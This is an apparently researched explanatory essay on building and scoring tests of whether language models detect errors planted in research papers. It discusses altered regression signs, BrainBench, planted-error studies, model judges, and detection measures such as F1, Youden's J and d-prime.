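Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. The total effect has a simpler form. If x rises by one unit everywhere, y changes by the same amount everywhere. Call that amount c. Each place's neighbours also change by c on average, so

c = ρc + β + θ, and therefore c = (β + θ) / (1 − ρ)

Suppose a study asks whether road spending raises output, and finds θ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4. The published β is 0.2, and the designer changes it to −0.2:

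| | β | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.6 = 1.17 |
| Altered | −0.2 | 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.50 |

In the altered table, road spending still raises output, but by less. To make the total effect negative, the designer would have to set β below −0.5.

Even with the minus sign, a town's spending may not reduce its own output. In an example with just two towns, each the other's only neighbour, one town spends an extra unit on roads. In the altered version, this directly lowers its output by 0.2. The neighbour's output rises by 0.5, and 0.4 of that rise, or 0.2, is added back to the first town's output, leaving it unchanged.

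An evaluator that worked this out and accepted the altered table would score a point lower than one that rejected it only because of the minus sign. *Spatial Impacts*, a teaching text, warns readers not to interpret coefficients as marginal effects in these models. Arbia himself had addressed this difficulty in *Testing Impact Measures in Spatial Autoregressive Models* (Arbia, Bera and colleagues, 2020), whose abstract explains that policy effects extend to neighbouring places. Yet the prompts in the 2025 study contain questions about the signs and significance of coefficients and don't mention total effects.

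Altering the coefficient on neighbours can go wrong even in a simpler model. *Cross-Sectional Spatial Regression in Stata* reports an example in which higher house values in an area have an effect of −0.29 on crime there, and higher values in neighbouring areas have an effect of +0.21, for a total of −0.08. If a designer reversed the sign of the second number, the total would become −0.50. People ordinarily expect wealthier places to have less crime, and the altered finding would fit that expectation better than the original does. This would be a poor test item anyway, because the original +0.21 was not statistically significant.

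Designers can avoid the problem by showing the calculated effects. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) recommends reporting direct effects (on the place itself), indirect effects (on other places) and their total. A designer could then reverse the total effect and adjust the other numbers to match.

### Signs on control variables

Most variables in a regression table are included to make the estimate for another variable more accurate. In the house-price study, distance is the variable of interest, and floor area, age and garage are controls. The table presents all their coefficients the same way, but those on the controls often can't be read straightforwardly as causal effects.

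Old houses, for example, are often close to the town centre, where buyers pay more. If the regression leaves out distance from the centre, the coefficient on age combines the wear on the building with the value of the location, and it could easily turn positive. *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis* (2020) describes this as a control partly capturing the effect of a related variable. A positive coefficient on age doesn't by itself show that the study is faulty. The estimate for distance to the plant can still be right, as long as houses of the same age and size are equally close to the centre whether they are near the plant or far from it.

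A control's coefficient can also omit the part of its effect that runs through the variable of interest. Suppose a researcher regresses earnings on schooling and controls for parents' income. Richer parents raise their children's earnings partly by paying for more schooling, but the regression holds schooling constant, so the coefficient on parents' income leaves that part out. The coefficient might even be negative, because among people with the same degree, those from poor families may have needed more talent to get it, and that talent also raises their pay.

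Researchers call reading every coefficient as a separate effect the "Table 2 fallacy", because medical papers often put their regression results in the second table. According to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, a 2013 article by Westreich and Greenland popularised the name. This reading is wrong because estimating each variable's full effect would require a separate set of controls, but a single regression uses the same set for all of them.

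*Lost without a cause* describes a study of 17 million people that put age, health behaviours and existing illnesses into one regression. Current smokers appeared to have a lower risk from COVID-19 than other people. Smoking causes some of those illnesses, so holding them constant hides some of its harm. The researchers warned against a causal reading, but readers made one anyway. An evaluator shown the regression table should ask about the smoking coefficient, but should not conclude that someone tampered with it.

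The controls in a regression also affect which sign is plausible for the variable of interest. *A First Course in Causal Inference* reanalyses a job training dataset in which the coefficient on training is −8,506 without any controls and +1,068 with all of them. An evaluator could easily explain a negative sign in the first regression but would have reason to question one in the second.

Arbia and colleagues focus on key coefficients, which should exclude many control variables, but they don't explain how they identified the key ones. It would be safer to always edit the coefficient named in a study's aim, as long as the study's design supports a causal interpretation.

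### "Suitable for publication"

The label on the publication question is the hardest to defend. The answer key requires the evaluator to approve one version of a summary and reject the other. Because the two versions differ only in their results, the evaluator can do this only by judging the study on what it found. The prompt also tells the evaluator to consider the signs and significance of the coefficients.

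A journal that chose papers this way would distort the evidence. Suppose a 10% rise in the minimum wage reduces employment by 1%, an elasticity of −0.1, and many sound studies estimate that elasticity with a standard error of 0.2. By chance, about 31% of them will get a positive estimate. If referees reject all of those, the remaining estimates will average about −0.20, twice the true effect. The next referee will see only studies that find job losses and will be even surer that a positive estimate must be wrong. Dube and Zipperer mention some evidence of publication bias in research on minimum wages, and experiments have found that human referees also prefer papers that find an effect to papers that find none.

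An unexpected sign can still be a reason to ask the authors to investigate before publication. But the evaluator could answer only yes or no, so it could not request a revision. It would be better to ask it what the authors need to explain before the paper is published.

### When a surprise deserves a flag

The other labels have a reasonable defence. In the kind of sense check that Arbia and colleagues had in mind, an evaluator can be right to flag a result that turns out to be true. The author has to write an extra paragraph in response, and occasionally discovers a mistake. If someone had asked Tol why two of his estimates showed gains from climate change, he might have gone back to the original studies and found the missing minus signs.

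This defence works for the house-price table, where almost any economist would want an explanation. It works less well for minimum wages, because an evaluator that questions positive employment effects but accepts negative ones is taking sides in an open dispute. The defence also means that some originals, such as Kennedy's family-room finding, should be labelled "needs explanation".

Designers could get better labels from economists who don't know which version is which. Each economist would read only one version of a paper and say whether the result needs an explanation. With three specialists reading each summary, 28 papers in two versions would require 168 short readings. Designers could keep the items the economists agree on and report the others separately. The economists might disagree on quite a few items. On the questions that all three *EconCausal* economists answered, agreement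 ranged from 87% on one task to 33% on another.

The economists could convey more of what they know by grading each result as impossible, contrary to theory, surprising or unremarkable. The evaluator could use the same scale, losing a few points for rating a surprising result contrary to theory and many for accepting an impossible one. If the economists found the original and altered versions equally plausible, as they might for a finding about minimum wages, the evaluator would score best by giving both the same grade.

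Some items can be judged wrong without expert opinion because they break an identity or a bound. Suppose a minimum wage study reports that pay rose by 2%, employment fell by 0.4% and the own-wage elasticity was −0.2. If the designer changes the fall in employment to a rise but doesn't change the elasticity, the table is wrong under every theory of the labour market. Or suppose households spend 60 cents of each extra dollar of after-tax income and save the other 40, counting debt repayment as saving. Reversing the sign on saving leaves 80 cents unaccounted for. A table is also wrong if it gives the richest tenth of households 8% of all income, since their share must be at least 10%.

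Some items have a certain answer key, but an evaluator can get them right by arithmetic alone, so a designer should score them separately.

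## Putting the question and checking what was found

Once the items and labels are ready, the designer decides what to ask the evaluator. For example, the designer could show it only the house-price table with the reversed sign on distance and ask whether the study is sound, show that table beside the original and ask which is real, or ask for a full referee report. An evaluator can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another because they require different amounts of work.

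### Three ways of asking

An editor would want a screening tool to give a yes/no verdict on a single version. That verdict depends on whether the evaluator can tell good results from bad ones and on how readily it objects to anything. This readiness to object varied greatly among the models in the spatial econometrics study.

When evaluators are forced to choose between two versions, their general leniency doesn't matter, because severe and lenient evaluators alike must pick one. But the format also tells the evaluator that one version is wrong, and because the texts are otherwise identical, comparing them shows where. The evaluator only has to decide whether the distance coefficient should be 6.2 or −6.2, without first having to find it among the others. A forced-choice score of 80% is therefore not comparable with a detection rate of 80%.

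Asking for an open referee report tells the evaluator the least about the planted error. The evaluator has to notice the negative coefficient, consider it important enough to mention, and explain what is wrong with it. If the evaluator doesn't mention distance, it may have missed the error or noticed it and preferred to write about the sample. Open reports are also the hardest to score, because someone has to read each one and decide whether any comment refers to the planted error.

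### How a prompt points to the error

In the spatial econometrics study, the prompt told the models where to look. How much help a question gives depends on its wording:

| Question | What the evaluator still has to do |
|---|---|
| Write a referee report on this study. | Decide what to check, find the coefficient, know its expected sign, and think it worth mentioning |
| List any errors in this study. | Decide what to check, find the coefficient and know its expected sign |
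| Do the signs of the coefficients agree with theory? | Find the coefficient and know its expected sign |
| Should the coefficient on distance be positive or negative? | Know the expected sign |

Asking several of these questions about the same items helps show why an evaluator fails. An evaluator that gets the last question right but never mentions distance in a report can apply the relevant economics but doesn't do so unprompted. If it gets the last question wrong, a better reviewing prompt is unlikely to help.

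An early experiment by Liu and Shah in 2023 used 13 papers, each with one deliberate error. According to Xi and colleagues, GPT-4 struggled to find the errors when asked to review the papers but did better when asked specifically for errors. Xi and colleagues therefore asked for errors directly in FLAWS, and had each model rank up to ten suspect passages by importance. The score depends heavily on how many of those passages are counted. GPT-5's first choice contained the planted error in 9.0% of papers, its first three in 19.2%, and all ten in 39.1%. A human checking the list would have to read many wrong suggestions to benefit from the highest figure.

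Asking about signs hints that one of them is wrong, which can make an evaluator more likely to flag sound tables. The designer should use the same prompt for originals and altered versions, so that this effect shows up as false alarms on the originals. The designer can also ask about signs when the planted error is somewhere else, such as an overstated claim in the conclusion. If the evaluator then catches far fewer errors, it was relying on the hint.

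### BrainBench and the forced choice

The forced choice between a real abstract and an altered one comes from BrainBench, which Luo and colleagues built to test whether models could predict the results of neuroscience experiments. Neuroscientists took abstracts from the 2023 issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience* and changed the findings, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase. They left the background and methods alone and changed any later phrase that would have revealed the original finding. The altered abstract had to be wrong about the brain without contradicting itself. The neuroscientists made 200 pairs this way, and GPT-4 made another 100, for which the researchers analysed the models' results separately.

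The 171 neuroscientists who took the test had ten years' experience on average, and each judged nine pairs of abstracts. They picked the real abstract 63.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 66.2% among answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%.

The people and the models did slightly different tasks. The neuroscientists saw the competing wordings marked in two colours and clicked on the set they believed. Luo and colleagues gave each model the two abstracts separately, without asking a question, and counted the one with the lower perplexity as its choice. This method uses small differences in probability that might not show up in a model's answer to a question. Luo and colleagues warn that questions in ordinary language may produce less reliable judgments, and the versions of their models tuned for conversation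 did worse than the untuned ones. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores are old, but most journals would still use a conversational product and read its answers.

Luo and colleagues also tested the models on only the sentences that contained an altered result. Accuracy fell sharply, so the models had been using the background and methods to judge which finding was more likely. The fall also makes it unlikely that clumsy editing explains the high scores, since an oddly worded sentence would still look odd on its own. Accuracy also dropped when the researchers mixed in results from other abstracts in the same subfield, so general neuroscience context was not enough.

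Models and people found different pairs difficult. The correlation between a model's difficulty ranking and the neuroscientists' was 0.15 on average, compared with 0.75 between models. This is a reason to combine human and machine judgment, and to be cautious about treating several models as independent referees.

### Why the likelier version may not be the sound one

To choose correctly in BrainBench, a model only has to find the real abstract slightly less surprising than its altered twin. A journal editor has one version of each paper and needs to know whether to worry about it. Here are invented perplexities for three economics studies:

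| Study | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling and pay | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Distance from a polluting plant | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Minimum wage and jobs | 9.4 | 9.6 |

The original has the lower perplexity every time, so the model scores 100% in a forced choice. Suppose instead that it judges one paper at a time and flags any with a perplexity above a cut-off. A cut-off of 7.0 catches all three altered versions but also flags two of the three originals. Raising it to 9.5 clears all the originals but catches only one altered version. Perplexity varies much more between studies than between the two versions of one study, and a forced choice hides the variation between studies.

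Evidence for this comes from the follow-up in which Luo and colleagues trained models on reversed text. Those models picked out the real abstracts as accurately as normally trained ones did, but assigned them significantly higher perplexity. The level of perplexity evidently depended on how a model was trained, while the difference between the two versions of an abstract indicated which result was real. An evaluator with a single submission can't calculate that difference because there is no second version. The follow-up shares two authors and all 200 test pairs with the original study, so it extends the finding but doesn't independently replicate it.

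Theory allows either sign for some findings, such as the minimum wage one. A designer who wants to use pairs for these findings could let the evaluator answer that both versions are plausible.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Asking for a verdict on one version avoids these problems, but the verdict alone doesn't show whether the evaluator detected the alteration. An evaluator might call the altered house-price table "unsound" because it shows buyers paying more to live beside a polluting plant, or because the regression leaves out the quality of local schools, which is also true of the original.

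Suppose an evaluator reads 20 altered summaries and calls 14 of them unsound, an apparent detection rate of 70%. When the designer asks for reasons, the evaluator identifies the planted error, a reversed coefficient, in six cases and cites a missing variable in the other eight. Its actual detection rate is therefore 30%.

Requiring a reason also exposes objections that pick the right coefficient but get the economics wrong. For example, an evaluator might write, "The coefficient on distance is suspicious because the standard error is too small." This identifies the altered number but not the problem with it. Whether it deserves credit depends on what the test is for. An editor might welcome any comment that makes the author recheck the coefficient, but this one isn't evidence of economic reasoning.

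### 357 errors in 30 papers

Zubeldia and colleagues used open reports and checked what each report had found. They took 15 astrophysics papers submitted to a preprint server on one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning papers from one day in July, all no longer than 20 pages and newer than the training data of every model in the test. Each paper was to receive 12 errors, one for every combination of four types and three levels of severity. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, which left 357 in total. These are some of the changes they made to the astrophysics papers:

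| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A figure from a cited paper goes from 14.3% to 16.5% | An observational study becomes a simulation | An upper limit becomes a lower limit |
| Numbers | The top of a range goes from 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract only | A slope of −1.5 becomes −5.1 | 14 galaxies become 140 |
| Mathematics | A minor term changes sign | A sum becomes a product | An extra term has the wrong units |
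| General | "Affect" replaces "effect" | The text mentions checks that the paper never reports | The abstract contradicts the body |

The twelve systems included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Code, each counted twice because it was run with two prompts. The short prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the long one contained nearly 6,000 words of instructions. The other four systems were three publicly available reviewers and Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which sends a paper to separate modules for citations, mathematics, numbers and general issues.

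The table shows the percentage of errors that six of the systems detected, with astrophysics first and machine learning second.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7 / 53.3 | 80.0 / 91.1 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 70.6 / 76.7 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2 / 57.8 | 79.5 / 91.1 | 75.6 / 91.1 | 72.7 / 84.4 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 26.7 / 60.0 | 91.1 / 86.7 | 71.4 / 71.1 | 55.6 / 75.6 | 61.0 / 73.3 |
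| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 20.9 / 57.8 | 79.1 / 84.4 | 55.0 / 77.8 | 58.1 / 68.9 | 53.3 / 72.2 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2 / 28.9 | 80.0 / 80.0 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 66.7 / 68.9 | 60.5 / 63.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4 / 0.0 | 13.3 / 4.4 | 2.4 / 11.1 | 26.7 / 28.9 | 11.9 / 11.1 |

Two of the public reviewers, small models trained on past reviews or for error detection, found less than 3% of the errors in either field. The third, Stanford's Agentic Reviewer, found 40.7% in astrophysics, the only field where it was tested.

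Skepthical's clearest advantage was on astrophysics citations, because it always downloads and reads the cited papers. Claude Code could have downloaded them too, but its logs contain no such downloads. In machine learning, where the models seem to have learned more of the literature, reading the cited papers gave Skepthical no advantage.

### What the severity levels add

Grading errors by severity lets a designer check whether an evaluator catches larger mistakes more often. Across the systems that found a meaningful number of errors, detection of astrophysics citation errors rose from 8.7% for subtle ones to 13.1% for clear ones and 24.3% for blatant ones. For numerical errors, it rose from 53.6% to 72.0%.

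Detection rates for general errors did not follow the scale. In machine learning, the systems found 71.1% of the subtle errors, 45.2% of the clear ones and 80.7% of the blatant ones. The designers had ranked errors by how much they mattered, not by how hard they were to find, so the subtle errors included typos, which are trivial but easy to see, while the clear ones included references to evidence that the paper didn't contain.

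Varying only the size of a single error would avoid this. The designer could change David Card's schooling coefficient from 0.100 to 0.15, 0.25 or 1.00 in different copies. If an evaluator flagged all three equally often and rarely flagged the original, it would probably be reacting to something other than the size of the number, such as its memory of the published figure.

### What happened when the prompt named the errors

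Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that named the four types of error and gave a short example of each. It gave little advice on finding the errors, so it tests almost entirely the effect of the hint. For each prompt, the table gives the percentage of astrophysics errors detected and, in parentheses, the percentage of objections to clean copies that were unfounded.

| Model | One sentence | Names the four types | Long instructions |
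|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 (8.7) | 68.9 (17.1) | 61.3 (3.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 (1.0) | 52.5 (19.3) | 53.3 (5.2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 (7.0) | 20.9 (27.3) | 37.3 (5.6) |

Naming the error types in the prompt raised detection for all three models but made their objections less reliable. Most of the added unfounded objections were about mathematics. The hint also changed which errors Gemini found. Its detection of mathematical errors rose from 2.4% to 40.5%, while its detection of general errors fell from 26.7% to 11.1%, even though the prompt named both types.

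The long instructions kept the rate of unfounded objections low in astrophysics but not in machine learning, where it was 11% to 23% with either of the more detailed prompts. Naming the types did, however, raise Gemini's detection in machine learning from 11.1% to 48.9%, which suggests that much of its poor score with the short prompt came from what its answers covered.

The prompt also affects how the systems compare. In astrophysics, Skepthical leads GPT-5.5 by 9.3 percentage points, but by only 1.7 when GPT-5.5 gets the 471-word prompt, and chance could easily explain a gap that small. Skepthical's developers ran the test and, to their credit, report this comparison.

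### Who decides that an error was found

Twelve systems reviewing 90 altered copies produced too many reports for people to read. Zubeldia and colleagues gave each report, with a list of the errors planted in that copy, to three models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model judged whether the report had identified each error, and the majority verdict stood. When the verdicts were uncertain or split, one of the three models reconsidered the case with the full paper. These rechecks reversed 2.7% of all decisions.

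The judges were unanimous on 93.5% of decisions in the first round. To test whether they were also right, one of the researchers checked every report on one astrophysics paper without knowing the panel's verdicts. The researcher and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the detection rate for that paper was 34.8% by the panel's count and 31.1% by the researcher's.

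Objections to the clean copies needed a different procedure, because there was no list to compare them with. GPT-4.1 first picked out the definite objections and set aside the tentative ones. Software then recalculated disputed numbers, and panels of models judged general complaints and complaints about citations. Each objection was classified as confirmed, false or ambiguous.

The false-positive rate is the share of objections judged false. On the 15 clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 made 131 objections with the short prompt, 12 of them false, and 69 with the long prompt, nine of them false. The long prompt led to fewer false objections but a higher false-positive rate, 13.0% compared with 9.2%. An editor who has to deal with each false objection would probably care more about how many there are per paper.

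The mathematical objections are the hardest to interpret. The checks rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with about 3% of general objections. But Zubeldia and colleagues checked the mathematics with Skepthical's own module. Skepthical had already run its mathematical claims through that module, so its objections may have been more likely to pass than its competitors'.

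### A larger test of detection

Nguyen and colleagues planted 3,365 errors in 74 papers, nearly ten times as many as Zubeldia and colleagues did. They did not try to measure false alarms. The best system, OpenAIReview running GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors in a subset of 24 papers, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. Both ran with the model's extended reasoning switched off, so these figures may understate what the model can do.

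OpenAIReview helped most with errors in prose. It caught 83.3% of false claims and 85.2% of errors in experimental design or interpretation, while the single prompt caught 67.0% of each. For small changes to equations, such as a reversed sign or a wrong subscript, OpenAIReview caught 47.3% and the single prompt 45.8%. Reading a paper passage by passage with a running summary evidently doesn't help much when the error is inside one equation. OpenAIReview's instructions also list things to check, including mathematical errors and overstated claims, which overlap with the errors the researchers planted, so some of its advantage may come from that list.

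How much a system writes also limits its score. Reviewer3 caught 26.5% of the errors, but it normally makes five to ten comments per paper. With 46 planted errors in the typical paper, even ten perfect comments would catch about 22% unless some covered several errors. If each paper had contained one error, an editor could have learned much more from Reviewer3's score about what it overlooks.

Each model missed some errors that others caught. Together, six models running in OpenAIReview caught 83.3% of the errors. But false alarms were not measured, so it is unknown how many unfounded comments an editor would have to read to gain the additional 11.7 points.

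Users of a public version of OpenAIReview voted on only 690 of its 27,587 comments, 407 in favour and 283 against. A language model then sorted the comments voted down by the likely reason for the vote. It classed 38.5% as false and 22.3% as correct points that the author had dismissed. These shares show that a rejected comment can be right, but they are a poor estimate of accuracy because people who vote are an unusual group and authors are not neutral judges of criticism.

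### Where machine matching goes wrong

Scoring requires a rule for how close a comment must come to the planted error. FLAWS gives credit when a model quotes a passage that contains the error or depends on it. A model can therefore get credit for quoting the distance coefficient even if it criticizes the units rather than the planted error.

Nguyen and colleagues are stricter. The comment must quote the altered text, and a judging model must rate the comment's explanation at least three out of five for describing the same error. That rules out the complaint about units, but it can also reject a good comment. Suppose an evaluator quotes the abstract's statement that prices rise with distance and objects that the table shows the opposite. It has found the reversed sign but gets no credit because it quoted the abstract instead of the table. FLAWS handles this case better because its list of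 acceptable passages also includes other passages that the error affects.

The exact amount of overlap required seems to matter little. On 58 errors in mathematics papers, Nguyen and colleagues counted 25 detections under their usual rule, 27 under a much looser one and 23 when they required the full text to match. They did not vary the judge or its pass mark, which involve more interpretation.

A judge may also favour comments that resemble its own writing. In FLAWS, the model that inserted an error also judges whether other models found it, and Nguyen and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash both to write errors and to judge explanations. Zubeldia and colleagues tested for favouritism by comparing how often judges credited reports from their own company's models with how often the other judges credited the same reports. Judges from the same company gave credit slightly less often, by 1.4 percentage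 points in astrophysics and 0.2 in machine learning, so favouritism towards a company's own models did not inflate the scores. This comparison would not detect a preference that all three judges share, perhaps for a confident style.

Checks of automatic scoring against human judgement look reassuring, but they cover the easier cases. Xi and colleagues had human annotators make 285 decisions about whether a model had found an error. They dropped the 32 on which the annotators disagreed and compared the automatic scoring with the other 253. The scoring credited 68 detections, six of them wrongly, and missed one that the annotators had accepted. Most of the mistakes favoured the evaluator, as in the check by Zubeldia and colleagues, but together they raised the overall detection rate by only about two percentage points.

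A designer can measure this generosity without more human readers by giving the judge the evaluator's report on the clean copy, along with the list of errors planted in the altered copy. The clean copy doesn't contain those errors, so any credit must come from loose matching or from a general complaint that happens to fit. Subtracting the rate of such credit from the rate on the altered copy gives a fairer estimate of what the planted errors contributed. This correction matters most for systems that write long reports.

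### When a false alarm is correct

Published papers contain mistakes that nobody planted, as Richard Tol's missing minus signs showed. In FLAWS, a model that reports one of these mistakes uses up one of its ten suggestions without earning credit. Xi and colleagues chose papers accepted by a leading conference partly to make such mistakes less likely.

Some objections to unaltered papers clearly have substance. Nguyen and colleagues compared machine-learning papers that had done well, judged by citations, awards or review scores, with papers that had done badly. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made an average of 22 comments on the weak papers and 16 on the strong ones. When a weak paper was paired with a strong one, the weak paper received more comments 83% of the time. Poor writing could account for part of this difference, and 16 comments on a strong paper must include some quibbles. But if every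 unprompted objection were invented, we would not expect weak papers to receive more of them.

Deciding which objections are right is much harder than matching comments to a list of planted errors. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked three models to judge general complaints about the clean papers, the correlation between any two models' judgments was between 0.32 and 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 for matching planted errors. The researchers did not check the judgments about clean papers against a human's, so the low false-positive rates are less certain than the detection rates.

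When a test has a single planted error, the designer can avoid most of these judgments by counting how often the evaluator objects to that point in the altered and original versions. The evaluator that called 14 of the 20 altered house-price summaries unsound might also reject nine of the originals, which looks like a false alarm rate of 45%. Suppose that eight of those nine rejections are about the missing school variable, a fair criticism of every version, and one is about the sign of the distance coefficient, which is where the error was planted. If the designer counts only objections to the sign, the detection rate is 6 out of 20 and the false alarm rate is 1 out of 20. An editor still has to read the comments about schools, so the designer should report how many there were and ask an economist to judge a sample of them.

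## Scoring the answers

Arbia and colleagues report only precision, recall and F1, with "sound" as the positive class. The false alarm rate is one minus recall, since a model that accepts 89% of the originals flags the other 11%. Deriving the detection rate from the reported figures takes some algebra.

### From precision back to detection

Let R be the share of originals that a model accepts (its recall) and A the share of altered summaries that it accepts. If the test has equal numbers of each, precision P is R / (R + A). Rearranging gives

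A = R(1 − P) / P

The detection rate is 1 − A, where A is the share of altered summaries that the evaluator misses. On the coefficient question, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.89, so A = 0.89 × 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 0.30. It caught about 70% of the altered summaries.

The table does this for all nine models. Only the F1 scores with "sound" as positive come from the study. The other columns are calculated here from the study's rounded figures.

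| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | F1, "sound" positive | F1, "unsound" positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 11% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3 | 73% | 13% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| o1 | 52% | 3% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% | 35% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 41% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 12% | 5% | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91% | 55% | 0.59 | 0.74 |
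| Grok-2 | 87% | 54% | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 93% | 58% | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The study's ANOVA can be used to check the rates in the table, because it gives overall accuracy without using precision or recall. The models' average accuracy is 70.5% based on the table and about 70% based on the ANOVA. For the publication question, the figures are 63% and 62%. Malformed answers, which the ANOVA seems to count as wrong, would explain the small differences.

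The distilled 8B model's detection rate could be from about 6% to 18%, depending on whether the two unexplained summaries were altered versions or originals. The other models' rates would change by about three percentage points at most.

Gemini has the lowest published F1 on this question and the highest detection rate. It caught 93% of the altered tables, but it also labeled 58% of the published ones unsound. Some of those labels may have been correct, since nobody checked that every published table agrees with theory. The distilled model missed 88% of the altered tables but has a higher published F1 than Gemini. With "unsound" as the positive class, its F1 falls to 0.21 and Gemini's rises to 0.74.

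### What approving everything earns

Imagine a program that answers "yes" to every question without reading the summary. On coefficients it would accept all the originals, for a recall of 1, and half of what it accepted would be sound, for a precision of 0.5. Its F1 would be

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

A program that answered "yes" every time would have a higher F1 than DeepSeek-R1, Grok-2 and Gemini, even though each of these models flagged altered tables at least 33 percentage points more often than originals. Its F1 would match that of the distilled model, which did only slightly better than the program at telling altered tables from originals. A program that answered "no" every time would be just as uninformative, but its F1 would be zero.

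### No wrong answers on variable choice

On variable choice, every model had a precision of exactly 1.00, meaning that none of the nine models' "yes" answers, about 4,900 in total, counted as a mistake under the answer key. If the key had labelled the altered summaries unsound on this question, precision would have been close to 0.5, because the models accepted nearly everything.

So the test contained no items for which "no" was the right answer, which means it did not test the models' judgment of variable choice. Recall shows that the models seldom objected to variables that published researchers had chosen, but not whether they would have objected to a bad one, such as the property tax bill in the house-price regression. This study therefore does not support the claim that language models "can expertly assess" variable choice, though the claim may well be true.

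The missing negative items also raise the score of the always-yes program. It would get an F1 of 1.00 on variable choice and 0.67 on each of the other two questions, an average of 0.78. Six of the nine models score lower overall, and only GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-Chat-V3 score higher.

### Subtracting false alarms

The simplest fix is to subtract the false alarm rate from the detection rate. Statisticians call the result Youden's J. It is 0 for any evaluator that flags altered and original items equally often, including one that approves everything, and 1 for a perfect evaluator. For GPT-4o on coefficients, it is 0.70 − 0.11 = 0.59. Some researchers instead report balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks evaluators in the same order.

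J also measures how much of a real difference between groups an imperfect evaluator detects. Suppose 10% of the papers at one journal and 30% at another contain a reversed sign. An evaluator with GPT-4o's rates would flag about 17% of papers at the first journal and 29% at the second. The measured gap is 12 points, about 0.59 times the true gap of 20. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend J for this reason to researchers choosing a model to judge other models' answers. In 100,000 simulated contests between three judges, picking the one with the best balanced accuracy gave the best ranking of models 75.2% of the time, compared with 61.7% for F1.

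However, J gives the same weight to missing 1% of the bad items as to flagging 1% of the good ones. In one real case from Collot and colleagues, two judges looked for 83 rule violations among 1,000 responses. The judge with the higher J caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the other caught 47 and raised 69. Collot and colleagues call the first judge superior, which is right for their purpose of comparing how often models break rules. But an editor who has to read every flag might not want 64 more false alarms for 16 more detections.

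### d-prime

J measures how well an evaluator performs at its current strictness. To compare evaluators as if they were equally strict, a designer can use signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how the theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say yes.

Applied to a planted-error test, the theory assumes that each summary produces some level of suspicion in the evaluator. Altered summaries produce more on average, but the two groups overlap. The evaluator flags everything above a threshold. A lower threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, while the distance between the two groups stays the same. That distance, measured in standard deviations, is d-prime, or d′:

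d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. For GPT-4o, z(0.70) is 0.53 and z(0.11) is −1.23, so their difference, d′, is 1.76. The threshold, usually written c, is minus the average of the two numbers, here 0.35. A positive c means the evaluator is biased against flagging.

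| Model (coefficients) | J | d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3 | 0.60 | 1.72 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| o1 | 0.49 | 1.94 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.47 | 1.29 | −0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.43 | 1.24 | −0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.36 | 1.24 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 0.35 | 1.24 | −0.82 |
| Grok-2 | 0.33 | 1.03 | −0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.07 | 0.49 | 1.40 |

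These figures are also recalculated from the published scores. The model o1 ranks third by J, ten points behind GPT-4o, but first by d′. Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini have different values of J but almost the same d′, so under the theory's assumptions they differ mainly in strictness.

### Why the two measures disagree

GPT-4o caught 70% of the altered tables with a false alarm rate of 11%, and o1 caught 52% with a rate of 3%. Deciding which model discriminates better requires guessing how many altered tables o1 would have caught if it had flagged tables as readily as GPT-4o did.

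J and d′ give different predictions for o1. If J stays fixed, o1's catch rate would remain 49 points above its false alarm rate, so it would catch 60%, which is less than GPT-4o. If d′ stays fixed, o1 would catch 76%, which is more than GPT-4o. The published scores can't show which prediction is right, because they cover each model at only one level of strictness.

Each scoring method depends on an assumption about how the evaluator works. According to *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022), subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate is valid only if memory is all-or-none. In a planted-error test, this would mean that the evaluator either identifies the version with certainty or guesses at random. Overall percent correct depends on the same assumption. Using d′ instead requires that the evaluator's level of suspicion be normally distributed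 for both originals and altered versions, with the same spread.

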